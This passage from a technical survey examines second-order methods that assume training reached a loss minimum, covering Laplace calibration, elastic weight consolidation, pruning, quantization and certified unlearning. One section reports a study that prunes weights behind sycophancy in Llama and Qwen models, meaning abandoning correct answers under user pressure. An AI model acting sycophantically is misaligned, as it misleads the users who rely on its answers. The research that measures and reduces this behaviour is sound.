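| AG News | 8.4 | 47.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| CR | 6.0 | 30.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| MR | 8.5 | 29.3 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| SST-2 | 5.5 | 26.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Choosing λ by the evidence gave values orders of magnitude below the estimates made before training, which made the models far too uncertain. When Kuśmierczyk and colleagues included the penalty during fine-tuning, the evidence instead gave values close to those estimates, and calibration was about as good as with their own method.

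This is the most direct sign that the assumption matters for language models, though it concerns the choice of loss and not early stopping. The result may also be partly circular, because a penalty shrinks the weights and the evidence formula computes λ from their size. Training with the penalty also improved the model's calibration before any Laplace correction, so the value of λ mattered less.

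The choice of λ also affects whether Laplace can flag unfamiliar inputs. The researchers tested how well its uncertainty separated AG News articles from film reviews, on a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 64 examples, the evidence-chosen λ scored 0.36, worse than chance, while the estimate made before training scored 0.86. With 4,096 examples, the evidence-chosen λ scored higher, 0.95 against 0.90.

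When calibration is the only goal, it is hard to do better than temperature scaling. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Qwen3 models, including versions that read images. Laplace performed inconsistently across data sets, and its memory use grew much faster with model size than that of the other methods. As the fine-tuning set grew, all the methods converged to similar calibration. On medical images with heavy noise added, Laplace made the model less confident in its wrong answers than ordinary fine-tuning did, but temperature scaling again did about as well.

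### Reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies a Laplace approximation to the about 512 weights in the last layer of a trained reward model, and uses the resulting uncertainty to choose which answers people should compare next.

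The assumption of a minimum is much easier to satisfy here. If the last layer is linear and the rest of the model is frozen, the usual preference loss is convex in the remaining weights. Adding a penalty gives the loss a single minimum, which a developer can reach with little computation. The penalty's coefficient λ must then be the same in the training loss and the Laplace formula.

But these error bars leave out uncertainty about the weights below the last layer. When Yang and colleagues applied Laplace only to the output layer's adapter, the calibration error on a medium-sized Winogrande set fell only from 23.0 to 22.6 per cent. Applying it to all the adapters lowered the error to 7.4 per cent. A reward model could therefore be badly wrong about an unfamiliar kind of answer even when the uncertainty estimated from its last layer is low.

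### Preserving earlier behaviour during fine-tuning

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick et al., 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation, which uses a Laplace approximation to keep a model from forgetting an earlier task. A developer might use the method to preserve a model's refusals of harmful requests while fine-tuning the model for customer service.

Let θ_A be the weights after training on the earlier task A. The method then trains on the new task B by minimizing

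L_B(θ) + ½∑Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)²,

where Fᵢ is the Fisher information for weight i on task A. Each weight has a spring that pulls it back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer where task A depends more on that weight.

The penalty comes from using the posterior after task A as the prior for task B. The developer no longer needs the data from task A, because a Gaussian around θ_A summarizes it. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) derives the penalty from a second-order expansion and drops the first-order terms because they vanish around the minimum. If training on task A did not converge, the penalty is missing the term g_A·(θ − θ_A), where g_A is the remaining gradient.

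Suppose task A is the two-parameter example, stopped at y = 1, and task B has loss ½·0.01·(y + 3)². Training on both losses together would leave y at 1 and task A's loss at 0.08. Elastic weight consolidation centres its penalty at 1 instead of at task A's minimum, 5, so y falls to −1 and task A's loss rises to 0.18. The penalty at −1 is only 0.02, a fifth of the actual increase in task A's loss. The penalty would also grow if y moved towards 5, even though that would improve task A.

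Whether omitting the linear term is a mistake depends on what the developer wants to preserve. To keep performance on task A, the developer should save g_A and include the term. It needs damping because it can push the weights a long way in flat directions. But a developer may want to preserve the behaviour that evaluators tested, even if training was unfinished. The quadratic penalty suits this goal because, with the full Fisher matrix, it approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions on task A's data. The approximation holds for small changes from any weights, for the same reason that the PBRF doesn't need a minimum. The usual method keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, so it can miss changes in predictions that depend on several weights at once.

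Storing a separate quadratic penalty for each task takes too much memory when there are many tasks. *Progress & Compress* (2018) keeps a single penalty. After each task, it adds that task's Fisher information to the penalty and re-centres the penalty on the latest weights. Re-centring again assumes a zero gradient, now for the sum of the new task's loss and the old penalty. If training stops early on each task, the method drops another nonzero gradient each time. The method also multiplies the old Fisher information by a factor below 1, partly so that the model can gradually forget a task on which learning had not converged. This weakens a misplaced penalty without correcting its centre, and it also weakens the protection of earlier behaviour.

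## Pruning and quantization with second derivatives

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and quantization rounds weights to values that take fewer bits to store. Both change the weights by known amounts, so a developer can use the second-order expansion of the loss to predict which changes will raise the loss the least.

### The cost of removing one weight

LeCun, Denker and Solla introduced Optimal Brain Damage, the first well-known method of this kind, in 1989. Removing weight i changes it by −wᵢ, so the expansion predicts a change in the loss of

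−gᵢwᵢ + ½hᵢᵢwᵢ²,

where gᵢ is the gradient for that weight and hᵢᵢ is its diagonal entry in the Hessian. At a minimum gᵢ is zero, which leaves ½hᵢᵢwᵢ². The method gives every weight this score and removes the weights with the lowest scores.

*SwiftPrune* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) still relies on the same assumption, applying its method to models that have "already converged to a local (or potentially global) minimum". *First-Order Error Matters* (Zheng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual premise as "well-trained models have nearly converged to local optima" and argues against relying on it.

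In the two-parameter example, training stopped at y = 1. Setting y to 0 raises the loss from 0.08 to 0.125, an increase of 0.045. The second-order term alone predicts an increase of ½·0.01·1² = 0.005, and the gradient term accounts for the remaining 0.04.

An error like this can change which weight the method removes. Suppose the model had a third weight, z, with a value of 1 and a curvature of 0.02, and the loss was already at a minimum with respect to z. Removing z would raise the loss by 0.01. Optimal Brain Damage would remove y first, although that raises the loss more than four times as much.

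The score also can't predict that removing a parameter would lower the loss unless the curvature is negative. If the minimum along y were at −5 instead of 5, changing y from 1 to 0 would lower the loss by 0.055, but the score would still be 0.005.

### Adjusting the remaining weights

Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi, Stork and Wolff published in 1993, lets the other weights move to make up for the one removed. It looks for the change δ that minimizes ½δᵀHδ while setting weight q to zero, so δ_q = −w_q. The solution is

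δ = −(w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q,

where e_q has a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. The predicted cost, which serves as the score, is

w_q²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq).

Suppose two weights each have a curvature of 1, and the off-diagonal Hessian entry between them is 0.9. Removing a weight with value 1 increases the loss by 0.5 if the other weight stays fixed, but by only 0.095 if the other weight rises by 0.9.

Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Size*, repeat this derivation without dropping the gradient. If n = −H⁻¹g is the Newton step, their result simplifies to

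(w_q + n_q)²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g.

The last term is the Newton decrement, which is the same for every weight, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest is the ordinary score, except that it uses the value the weight would have after the Newton step. For y, that value is 5, so the formula gives 25/200 − 0.08 = 0.045, the correct answer.

WoodTaylor, a 2020 method by Singh and Alistarh, keeps the gradient in this way and estimates the Hessian from the gradients of individual examples. Keeping the gradient also adds a Newton step for all the remaining weights to the compensating update. In the two-parameter example, removing x, which is already zero, would move y from 1 to 5. This helps here because it finishes the training. In a large network, however, the Newton step can be huge in flat directions and depends heavily on the data sample.

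Some methods prune during training, when the gradient is clearly not zero. *FGGP* (Zhu, Bezek and Goksel, 2024) first selects the half of the weights with the smallest gradients, then removes the smallest weights in that half. This confines pruning to weights for which the gradient term matters least. FGGP was the most accurate method in most of the paper's tests on small image classifiers. But the gradients come from a mini-batch, so the selection partly reflects noise.

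### Asking each layer to reproduce itself

SparseGPT, a pruning method, and GPTQ, a quantization method, largely avoid the problem by replacing the model's loss with a separate objective for each layer. Let w be one row of a layer's weight matrix, and let X hold the layer's inputs for a sample of text, with one column per token. The methods look for compressed weights ŵ that minimize

‖ŵX − wX‖².

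This objective is zero when ŵ = w and can't be negative, so the original weights minimize it exactly, wherever training stopped. Its Hessian is 2XXᵀ, which has no negative eigenvalues, and damping makes any zero eigenvalues positive. The PBRF, which explains what influence functions compute, also measures change from the present model. Kang and colleagues also use a layer objective of this type, so they didn't need to assume that training had converged.

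GPTQ rounds one column of the weight matrix at a time and uses the Optimal Brain Surgeon update to adjust the columns it hasn't reached. All the rows receive the same inputs, so they can share one inverse Hessian. This makes the method practical for models with hundreds of billions of weights.

The layer objective removes the false assumption, but the model's own loss still has a nonzero gradient. In the two-parameter example, suppose the objective is to keep y near its present value, so that it equals ½·0.01·(y − 1)². Setting y to 0 then raises the objective by exactly 0.005, as the second-order term predicts, but raises the model's loss by 0.045.

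As with elastic weight consolidation, preserving the behaviour that evaluators tested may matter more than keeping the loss low, because a change that lowers the average loss could still weaken the model's refusals. The layer objective preserves outputs, but only on the sample text. Developers commonly use 128 passages of ordinary web text, which may contain few requests that a model should refuse.

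### How the gradient returns

Layers are compressed in order, so each layer receives inputs from layers that have already changed. Let X̃ be a layer's inputs in the original model and X its inputs after the earlier layers have been quantized. GPTQ uses wX, the output of the original weights on the altered inputs, as its target. This keeps the gradient at zero, but the target differs from the original output, wX̃.

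Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GPTAQ*, again use wX̃, the original weights' output on the original inputs, as the target. The original weights no longer minimize the objective. Its gradient at those weights is −2rXᵀ, where r = wX̃ − wX. The update therefore includes an added Newton step, rXᵀ times the inverse of XXᵀ for the weights not yet quantized. For example, if a weight of 1 originally received an input of 1 but now receives 0.9, the target output is 0.9 in GPTQ but 1 in GPTAQ, which requires a weight of about 1.11.

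Li and colleagues applied GPTQ to Llama 3 8B and found that the difference between the inputs grew with depth. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) proves a bound on this difference in which every later block can magnify the errors of earlier ones.

Zheng and colleagues' method, FOEM, looks for a gradient within a single layer. As GPTQ rounds the early columns, it moves the later ones away from their original values, and FOEM adds a correction proportional to the distance moved. The paper's explanation that this movement creates a gradient is incomplete, because in exact arithmetic each GPTQ update leaves the remaining weights at their best values given the columns already rounded, so the gradient of the layer objective with respect to those weights is zero.

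Damping changes this by restraining each update, which leaves a gradient of −λ times the distance moved, where λ is the amount of damping. FOEM may therefore work partly by undoing the damping. Its published algorithm adds the correction, as this explanation requires, although the formula in the paper subtracts it.

The table gives Zheng and colleagues' results for models stored at 3 bits per weight. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on Wikipedia text, so lower is better.

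| Model | Original | GPTQ | GPTAQ | FOEM | GPTAQ and FOEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.48 | 6.38 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 6.36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.32 | 3.87 | 3.85 | 3.83 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.13 | 9.87 | 8.79 | 8.40 | 8.25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.75 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.81 | 16.5 | 13.8 | 14.9 | 13.1 |

The corrections help most where GPTQ degrades the model most, and they make little difference for Llama 2. At 4 bits, FOEM improved the perplexity of Llama 3 8B only from 6.55 to 6.54. The paper reports a much larger gain for Llama 3 70B at 3 bits, from 51.7 to 74.9 per cent on a test of general knowledge. That comparison isn't reliable, because every GPTQ result in that row of the paper's table is identical to the one listed for Llama 2 13B.

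*G²PTQ* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader objective that requires each transformer block to reproduce the original block's output. It recomputes the gradient and Hessian before quantizing each block. Without this step, the gradient would be zero, because the original weights reproduce the original outputs exactly. In all three methods, the gradient therefore comes from compression and would appear even if pretraining had ended at a perfect minimum.

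Their tests on Qwen3-0.6B at 3 bits show the effect of the gradient term directly. The last column gives the average accuracy on seven sets of common-sense questions.

| Version | KL divergence from original | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 11.3 | 49.3% |
| GPTQ | 1.50 | 55.6 | 33.1% |
| Block objective, recomputed Hessian, no gradient | 0.45 | 17.3 | 38.6% |
| The same with the gradient | 0.36 | 17.5 | 39.2% |
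| Full method, which also matches the final predictions | 0.33 | 16.1 | 39.8% |
| Full method without a limit on the gradient step | 25.3 | Over a trillion | 29.0% |

Most of the improvement over GPTQ came from the broader objective. Adding the gradient brought the predictions closer to the original model's but slightly raised perplexity.

The last row shows how dangerous an unrestricted Newton step can be. Liu and colleagues scale the step down so that its predicted improvement is at most a set multiple of the estimated loss change from rounding the weight. This serves the same purpose as damping.

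Quantizing large current models to 4 bits leaves less lost accuracy to recover. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion weights, average accuracy was 78.3 per cent before quantization, 77.6 per cent with GPTQ and 78.0 per cent with the variant of G²PTQ that recomputes its estimates most often.

### Gradient scores for the whole model

Other pruning methods score weights by their effect on the model's own loss, so they can't avoid the gradient term by choosing a different target. One of them, LLM-Pruner (2023), removes groups of interdependent weights. *Pruner-Zero* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes LLM-Pruner's scores as using both the gradient and an approximate Hessian. Including the gradient makes sense even if training converged, because these methods compute the loss on a small sample of text, where the gradient is generally not zero.

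Das and colleagues' score also uses gradients, but it is less of a first-order method than it appears. They computed a gradient for each of 128 passages and tried two ways of combining them. Adding the gradients gives the first-order term in the Taylor expansion, up to a constant factor. Taking a norm across the passages, such as the square root of the summed squares, discards the signs, so gradients that would cancel in the sum no longer do.

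The next table compares older scores for Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, with half its weights removed. Wanda, another pruning method, multiplies each weight's size by the norm of its input.

| Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 5.47 |
| Weight size alone | 16.03 |
| Weight times summed gradient | 119.72 |
| Weight times norm of the passages' gradients | 7.09 to 7.17 |
| SparseGPT | 7.00 |
| Wanda | 6.92 |
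| Wanda plus the gradient norm | 6.86 |

The summed gradient did worst by far, even worse than weight size alone. Much of that gradient is probably noise, since there were only 128 passages. A purely first-order score also treats a weight as unimportant whenever its gradient is small, even if the loss rises steeply around it.

The gradient norm works much better because it measures curvature. The average squared gradient of a weight across examples is a standard estimate of its diagonal entry in the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Multiplying the weight by the square root of that average ranks weights as Optimal Brain Damage would with this estimate. Wanda likewise ranks weights as Optimal Brain Damage would if applied to the layer objective, where each diagonal entry of the Hessian is twice the squared norm of the input. Das and colleagues' final score therefore combines two curvature scores.

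Another of their tests supports this reading. The gradient term in the derived formula has a minus sign. When they kept the minus sign but replaced the gradient with the norm, perplexity rose above 9,000, compared with about 6.9 when they used a plus sign.

A revised version of the paper adds results for newer models. With half its weights removed, Qwen3-14B had an average accuracy on six common-sense tasks of 73.2 per cent with the combined score, 72.9 with Wanda and 72.4 with SparseGPT, compared with 74.7 for the original. On two programming benchmarks, Qwen3-8B fell from 64.2 per cent to 36.0 with the combined score, 34.8 with Wanda and 25.0 with SparseGPT. The difference between Wanda and the combined score was small compared with the loss from pruning itself.

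Dong and colleagues used a program to search for a good pruning score. The program combined and mutated formulas and tested them by the perplexity of the pruned model. The winning formula multiplies the square of the weight by the rescaled size of its gradient. It also ignores the gradient's sign, so the score doesn't show whether removing a weight would raise or lower the loss.

None of these results tests the effect of leaving out the true average gradient at the end of pretraining. A direct test would compute a second-order score for the whole model with and without that gradient, using a large sample of the training data, and compare both predictions with the actual change in loss after removing a weight.

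### Locating the weights behind a behaviour

Safety researchers also use pruning scores to find the weights that produce a particular behaviour. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, October 2026) does this for sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to give up a correct answer because the user suggests another or expresses doubt.

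For each model, the researchers collected 512 examples of sycophantic answers. They scored each weight w by the average of −w ∂ℓ/∂w over these examples, where ℓ is the loss on the sycophantic answer. A high score predicts that removing the weight would make such answers less likely. They used 512 ordinary examples to identify weights that mattered for other abilities, and protected the most important of these. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero.

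Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and new kinds of pressure, while general abilities changed little. The models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using examples of deference to reliable sources instead of to users, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as in the original selection. Repeating the original selection with different random seeds gave an overlap of 70 to 85 per cent. The researchers conclude that sycophancy and useful updating share part of their mechanism.

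This score keeps the gradient and drops the curvature, the opposite of Optimal Brain Damage. It doesn't assume a minimum, and it would be useless at a minimum of the loss on the sycophantic answers because every weight would score zero. In the two-parameter example, it gives y a score of 0.04, close to the true 0.045. But it gives zero to the third weight, z, which is at its own minimum. If the curvature along z were 10 instead of 0.02, removing z would raise the loss by 5, but its score would still be zero.

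Shapira and colleagues set out these limits in an appendix. For a set of removed weights, the second-order term is

½∑w²h_ww + ½∑wv·h_wv,

where the first sum covers each weight w and the second covers each ordered pair of different weights w and v. The first sum is large if a removed weight lies in a steep direction. The second contains the interactions. Two weights can back each other up, so that removing either does little but removing both does a great deal, or two high-scoring weights can do the same job, so that their scores overstate their joint effect. The researchers point out that removing few weights doesn't guarantee a small second-order term, because the curvature may be concentrated on exactly those weights.

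These errors matter more when explaining a model than when compressing it. A developer who removes the wrong weights loses some accuracy and can measure how much, but a researcher who relies on the wrong score may attribute a behaviour to the wrong part of the model, or miss a backup that could restore the behaviour after further training.

The sycophancy study avoids part of this problem because the researchers removed the weights and measured the effects. This is good evidence that the 1,000 weights matter together, but weaker evidence that they are the main weights involved. The one-third overlap is limited in the same way, since both selections used the same score and would miss the same steep, low-gradient weights.

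A researcher can check how much the first-order score leaves out without computing the whole Hessian. If δ is the planned change to all 1,000 weights, one Hessian-vector product Hδ per batch of examples gives the second-order term ½δᵀHδ. The researcher can compare this term with the sum of the first-order scores before removing any weights, then compare the total of the two with the measured change in loss afterwards. The check covers only the chosen weights, so finding weights that the first-order score missed would still require a score that includes curvature.

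## Certificates that data has been unlearned

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer depends on certain training examples. A developer may need it when someone asks a company to delete their personal data, or when the training set turns out to contain planted examples. Retraining from scratch without those examples always works, but it takes too much computation for a large model. Updates that take less computation only approximate retraining, and certified unlearning puts a mathematical bound on the error.

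A mistake in a certificate is easy to miss, because the developer never trains the model that would serve for comparison.

### What a certificate promises

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) gave the standard definition in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. Training and unlearning both involve some randomness, so each produces a distribution over possible weights. For any set of weights, let P be the probability that the unlearned model falls in the set, and Q the probability that a model retrained without the data does. The update is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set,

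P ≤ e^ε·Q + δ and Q ≤ e^ε·P + δ.

Here ε and δ are unrelated to the example weight and the weight change of earlier sections. Each set represents a test that an attacker might run on the weights. When ε is 1 and δ is negligible, a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of retrained models as having seen the deleted data can flag at most 2.7 per cent of unlearned ones. At ε = 100 the factor e^ε is about 10⁴³, so the bound rules out almost nothing. At δ = 1 both inequalities hold for any two models.

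The definition comes from differential privacy, which requires that changing any one training example hardly changes the distribution of trained models. A differentially private model needs no unlearning update, but the noise added during training usually lowers its accuracy a lot.

Unlearned weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal that the deleted data was used in training. Guo and colleagues describe a regression in which one weight is nonzero only if a particular example was in the training data. If an update shrinks this weight to 0.0001, it is very close to its retrained value of zero, but anyone who sees it can still tell that the example was there. Certified methods therefore bound the remaining error and add enough noise to hide it.

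### The Newton step, the residual and the noise

Guo and colleagues' method applies to linear models, such as logistic regression, that are trained with a penalty on the squared weights. The loss is a sum over n examples, not an average. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, meaning its curvature is above some positive value in every direction, so it has a single minimum.

Let Δ be the gradient of the loss on the example to be removed, including that example's share of the penalty. Let H be the Hessian on the remaining examples, also at the trained weights θ*. At the minimum the full gradient is zero, so the gradient on the remaining examples is −Δ, and a Newton step on them gives

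θ⁻ = θ* + H⁻¹Δ.

This is the influence-function estimate, except that the Hessian leaves out the deleted example.

The gradient residual is the gradient on the retained data after the update. If it is zero, θ⁻ is exactly the retrained model. In general it equals

(H′ − H)H⁻¹Δ,

where H′ is the average Hessian along the line from θ* to θ⁻. The residual therefore comes only from changes in curvature. In least-squares regression the curvature is constant, so the residual is zero and the certificate holds with ε = 0 and no noise. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, the residual is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where λ is the strength of the penalty per example. With λ = 0.01 and 100,000 examples, that is 0.1.

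During training, the developer adds a random linear term b·θ to the loss, where each entry of b is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the update leaves a residual u, then θ⁻ is the exact minimum of the retained loss with b − u in place of b. If u is small compared with the noise, an attacker can't tell an imperfect update under b from exact retraining under b − u. The total residual must stay below σε/√(2 ln(1.5/δ)), which is 0.23σ for ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. The developer adds up the residual bounds for successive deletions and retrains when the total passes this limit. A model trained without the random term can't get this certificate afterwards.

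In one test, the linear model classified film reviews using features from RoBERTa. A deletion took 0.07 seconds, compared with 61.5 seconds for retraining. In another, it classified photographs of scenes using features from a large image network. Accuracy fell from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent when the model had to allow for over 10,000 deletions before retraining. In both tests the certificate covered only the final linear layer. The researchers treated the data used to train the frozen network as public, so that nobody would ask for its deletion.

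### Two updates that agree only at a minimum

A developer could write the update with either of two gradients:

- θ* + H⁻¹Δ, using the gradient on the deleted data;
- θ* − H⁻¹g_r, using the gradient g_r on the retained data.

The full gradient g is g_r + Δ, so the two results differ by H⁻¹g and agree only if g is zero. The deleted-data form takes less computation because it needs gradients for only a few examples.

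Suppose the developer in the two-parameter example runs the update with no data to delete. Then Δ is zero, so the deleted-data form leaves y at 1, with a gradient residual of 0.04. The retained-data form moves y to 5, which is extra training rather than unlearning.

Now suppose the developer deletes the example labelled 3 from the 100-example version. The table uses average gradients.

| Update | y afterwards | Actual gradient residual | Residual according to the formula |
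|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted-data form | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Retained-data form | 5.02 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is quadratic, so the formula gives a residual of zero. A developer using the deleted-data form would issue a perfect certificate, without adding noise, for a model four units from the retained-data minimum.

If "retrained" instead means running the original 223 steps again without the example, the result is y = 1.004. The deleted-data form ends 0.024 away from that value, six times as far as the unmodified model. The retained-data form ends about 4 away but is still better for privacy, because its result, 5.02, depends only on the remaining labels and so contains no information about the deleted one.

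Guo and colleagues note that their result extends to approximate minimizers with a small additional error term. If the full gradient g is nonzero, the residual becomes g + (H′ − H)H⁻¹Δ, so a developer could start the running total at the length of g instead of zero. For a linear model this term can be small, since standard optimizers get very close to the minimum of a strongly convex loss. But it has to be very small, because in the logistic example an average gradient of 0.000001 adds up to 0.1 over 100,000 examples, as much as the whole bound for one deletion.

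In the two-parameter example, the summed gradient is 4. Hiding it at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 18, which would scatter the minimum along y by the same amount. Adding that much noise would make the certificate valid but leave the model useless.

### Extending the Newton step to deep networks

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, drop the requirement that the loss be convex. They damp the Hessian so that it can be inverted, limit the length of the weight vector during training, and add Gaussian noise after the update. The noise's standard deviation must be at least (D/ε)√(2 ln(1.25/δ)), where D is a bound on the distance between the updated and retrained weights.

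For a fully trained model and an exactly inverted Hessian, their bound is

D = 2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min),

where λ is the damping, λ_min is the smallest Hessian eigenvalue, and M limits how fast the Hessian changes. Two weight vectors of length at most C can never be more than 2C apart. If λ_min is zero or negative, as is usual in neural networks, D is never below 2C. The developer could skip the Newton step, add the same noise and have an equally strong guarantee.

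Zhang and colleagues account for unfinished training by assuming that the gradient has length at most G, both for the original model on all the data and for the retrained model on the retained data. This adds G/(λ + λ_min) to the bound. Another part of the bound covers errors in approximating the inverse and is proportional to 2LC + G, where L is an upper limit on the curvature.

Their proof for this case still replaces the retained-data gradient with the deleted-data one, which is valid only if the full gradient is zero. Correcting the step roughly doubles the contribution of G. Their version for repeated deletions uses the retained-data gradient, so it avoids the problem. The correction makes little practical difference because the rest of the bound is very loose. For their CIFAR-10 network, C is 20, M is 1 and λ is 200, so 2C(MC + λ) is 8,800. Raising G from 0 to 1 increases the main part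 of the bound by about 0.01 per cent and the part for approximate inversion by 2.5 per cent.

The guarantee also depends on constants the researchers chose by hand, with L and M set to 1 and λ_min set to 0. For their digit classifier, they measured a Hessian norm of about 12 on mini-batches, so L = 1 is too low. They acknowledge that such choices make the calculated certification level imprecise.

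The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 for the digit classifier, and 0.001 for the CIFAR-10 network and for ResNet-18, the largest model they tested. They report values of ε between 100 and 5,000, with δ between 0.1 and 1. Even these values of ε look too low. The measured distance between the unlearned and retrained CIFAR-10 weights was about 26, and the noise formula then gives ε ≈ 59,000 at δ = 0.1. The formula holds only for ε below 1, and larger values of ε need more noise than it gives.

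Neither weight vector is longer than 20, so a distance of 26 means the cosine between them is at most 0.14. Raising the damping from 0 to 10,000 reduced this distance only from 26.5 to 26.2. As in the warm-start gap for influence functions, the retrained network had probably ended at a different minimum, which no local step would reach.

Tests of the models' behaviour gave mixed results. On the deleted CIFAR-10 images, the original model scored 88.0, the certified model 87.8 and the retrained model 82.7, so the update had removed little of the original model's advantage. But the certified model took 25 epochs to relearn the deleted images, while the retrained model took 17. An attack that guesses which images were in the training set was also slightly less accurate against the certified model.

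### Flat directions and biased requests

More training reduces the gradient but can make the Hessian harder to invert. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rank of a small image classifier's Hessian fell during training, leaving many zero eigenvalues. With too little damping, the update steps were so large that they ruined the model, so the damping needed careful tuning. In a language model, the damping would also have to outweigh the negative eigenvalues.

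Their repair adds a penalty on the cube of the distance moved. This sets the damping to a constant times that distance, so longer steps are damped more. With a constant of 0.01 in the two-parameter example, the retained-data update would move y by 1.56 instead of 4. The method uses the retained-data gradient, so it doesn't assume that training finished, but it has no (ε, δ) guarantee.

Deletion requests also tend to come in clusters, for example from one country or about one topic. Guo and Cao (2026) study this in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*. Deleting a cluster changes the mix of the remaining data, which makes a single Newton step a worse approximation to retraining. When they applied Zhang and colleagues' method to a CIFAR-10 network, the unlearned model fell further behind the retrained one as the shift grew.

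Guo and Cao instead take several Newton steps on the retained data. They limit the length of each step and accept it only if it reduces the loss by a large enough fraction of the predicted decrease. Their bound on the final gradient starts from the retained-data gradient at the trained weights, so it explicitly accounts for unfinished training. But the bound grows with every step, even when the actual gradient shrinks.

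### Repeated deletions

A model that starts at an exact minimum of its loss is no longer at one after an approximate deletion. Guo and colleagues handle this by subtracting a linear term from the loss so that the current weights minimize it exactly, much as Schioppa and colleagues did for influence functions. The worst-case residual then grows in proportion to the number of deletions.

*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) works out how many Newton steps each deletion needs in strongly convex regression models where the number of weights is proportional to the number of examples. The answer depends on whether the developer may keep a private copy of the model without noise, and on whether the certificate covers each release separately or the whole sequence. The second condition matters because an attacker can learn more by comparing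 many releases than from any one of them.

| What the developer keeps | Each release certified separately | Whole sequence certified |
|---|---|---|
| A private copy without noise | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Only the released, noisy model | 2 steps | 3 steps |

These numbers are upper bounds that hold with high probability, and the researchers prove that the bounds can't be lowered in general for the chosen noise levels.

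Their theory assumes an exact fit at the start, but the algorithm checks later fits by computing the gradient on the retained data after each step. It accepts the model only if that gradient is small enough. If the curvature is at least μ in every direction, a model whose gradient has length r is within r/μ of the minimum. The same check would detect a model whose original training had stopped early, and further steps would complete the training.

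One test certified a whole sequence of data deletions for a logistic regression model with 300 weights. At the 300th deletion, the model started 3,347 times as far from the retrained model as the tolerance allows. One Newton step reduced this distance to 139 times the tolerance, and the accepted model was at 0.028 times the tolerance. In a related test, only 14 of 3,000 deletions needed more than three Newton steps, and gradient descent took about 125 times as many operations as Newton's method.

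The check doesn't work for neural networks, because they have no such μ. Their gradient could be small at a saddle point, or at a point far from the minimum along a flat direction. Shang and colleagues leave non-convex models to future work.

### Certificates that need no minimum

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* by fine-tuning with noise. The developer scales the weights down to a length of at most C₀, then trains on the retained data. Each step limits the gradient to length C₁ and adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights.

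To see why this works, imagine taking the same steps from the original model and from one retrained without the deleted data. The two runs start at most 2C₀ apart. From then on both use only retained data, and a gradient step with learning rate η can push them apart by at most 2ηC₁. The noise gradually hides the difference. Without weight decay, T steps are enough if the noise variance is

9 ln(1/δ)(C₀ + C₁ηT)²/(ε²T).

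This argument doesn't depend on the gradient, the Hessian or how training ended. But the certificate compares the result with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps, so a procedure that destroyed both models would also pass.

The researchers deleted a random tenth of the training data with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, then finished with ordinary fine-tuning. A CIFAR-10 network with 20,000 weights reached 50 per cent accuracy in 23 epochs, compared with 30 for retraining. A three-layer classifier on top of a frozen ResNet-18 reached 85 per cent accuracy in 9 epochs, 10 per cent fewer than retraining.

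Little of the original model may survive this process. In the plotted run, weight decay halves the weights at every step, so after 30 steps the original weights have shrunk to a billionth of their size. Each step also adds noise with a total length of about 35, while the gradient moves the weights by at most 0.1. Koloskova and colleagues attribute the fast recovery to information left over from the original training, but the recovery might instead come from starting the fine-tuning with weights of a different size.

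*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives a more general argument. The guarantee for noisy fine-tuning holds for any two starting models, even if one is untrained. If noisy fine-tuning reliably turned a trained model into a good unlearned one within T steps, it would do nearly as well from random weights, which would make it a faster way to train from scratch. So a method with a certificate this general can't both reach good accuracy and be much faster than the fastest retraining.

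When they used noisy fine-tuning on ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88 per cent to below 20 and didn't recover in 300 further steps. Their version adds noise to one block of weights at a time, which greatly reduced the loss of accuracy. It also replaces the worst-case starting distance with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models, so the certificate holds only if that estimate is right.

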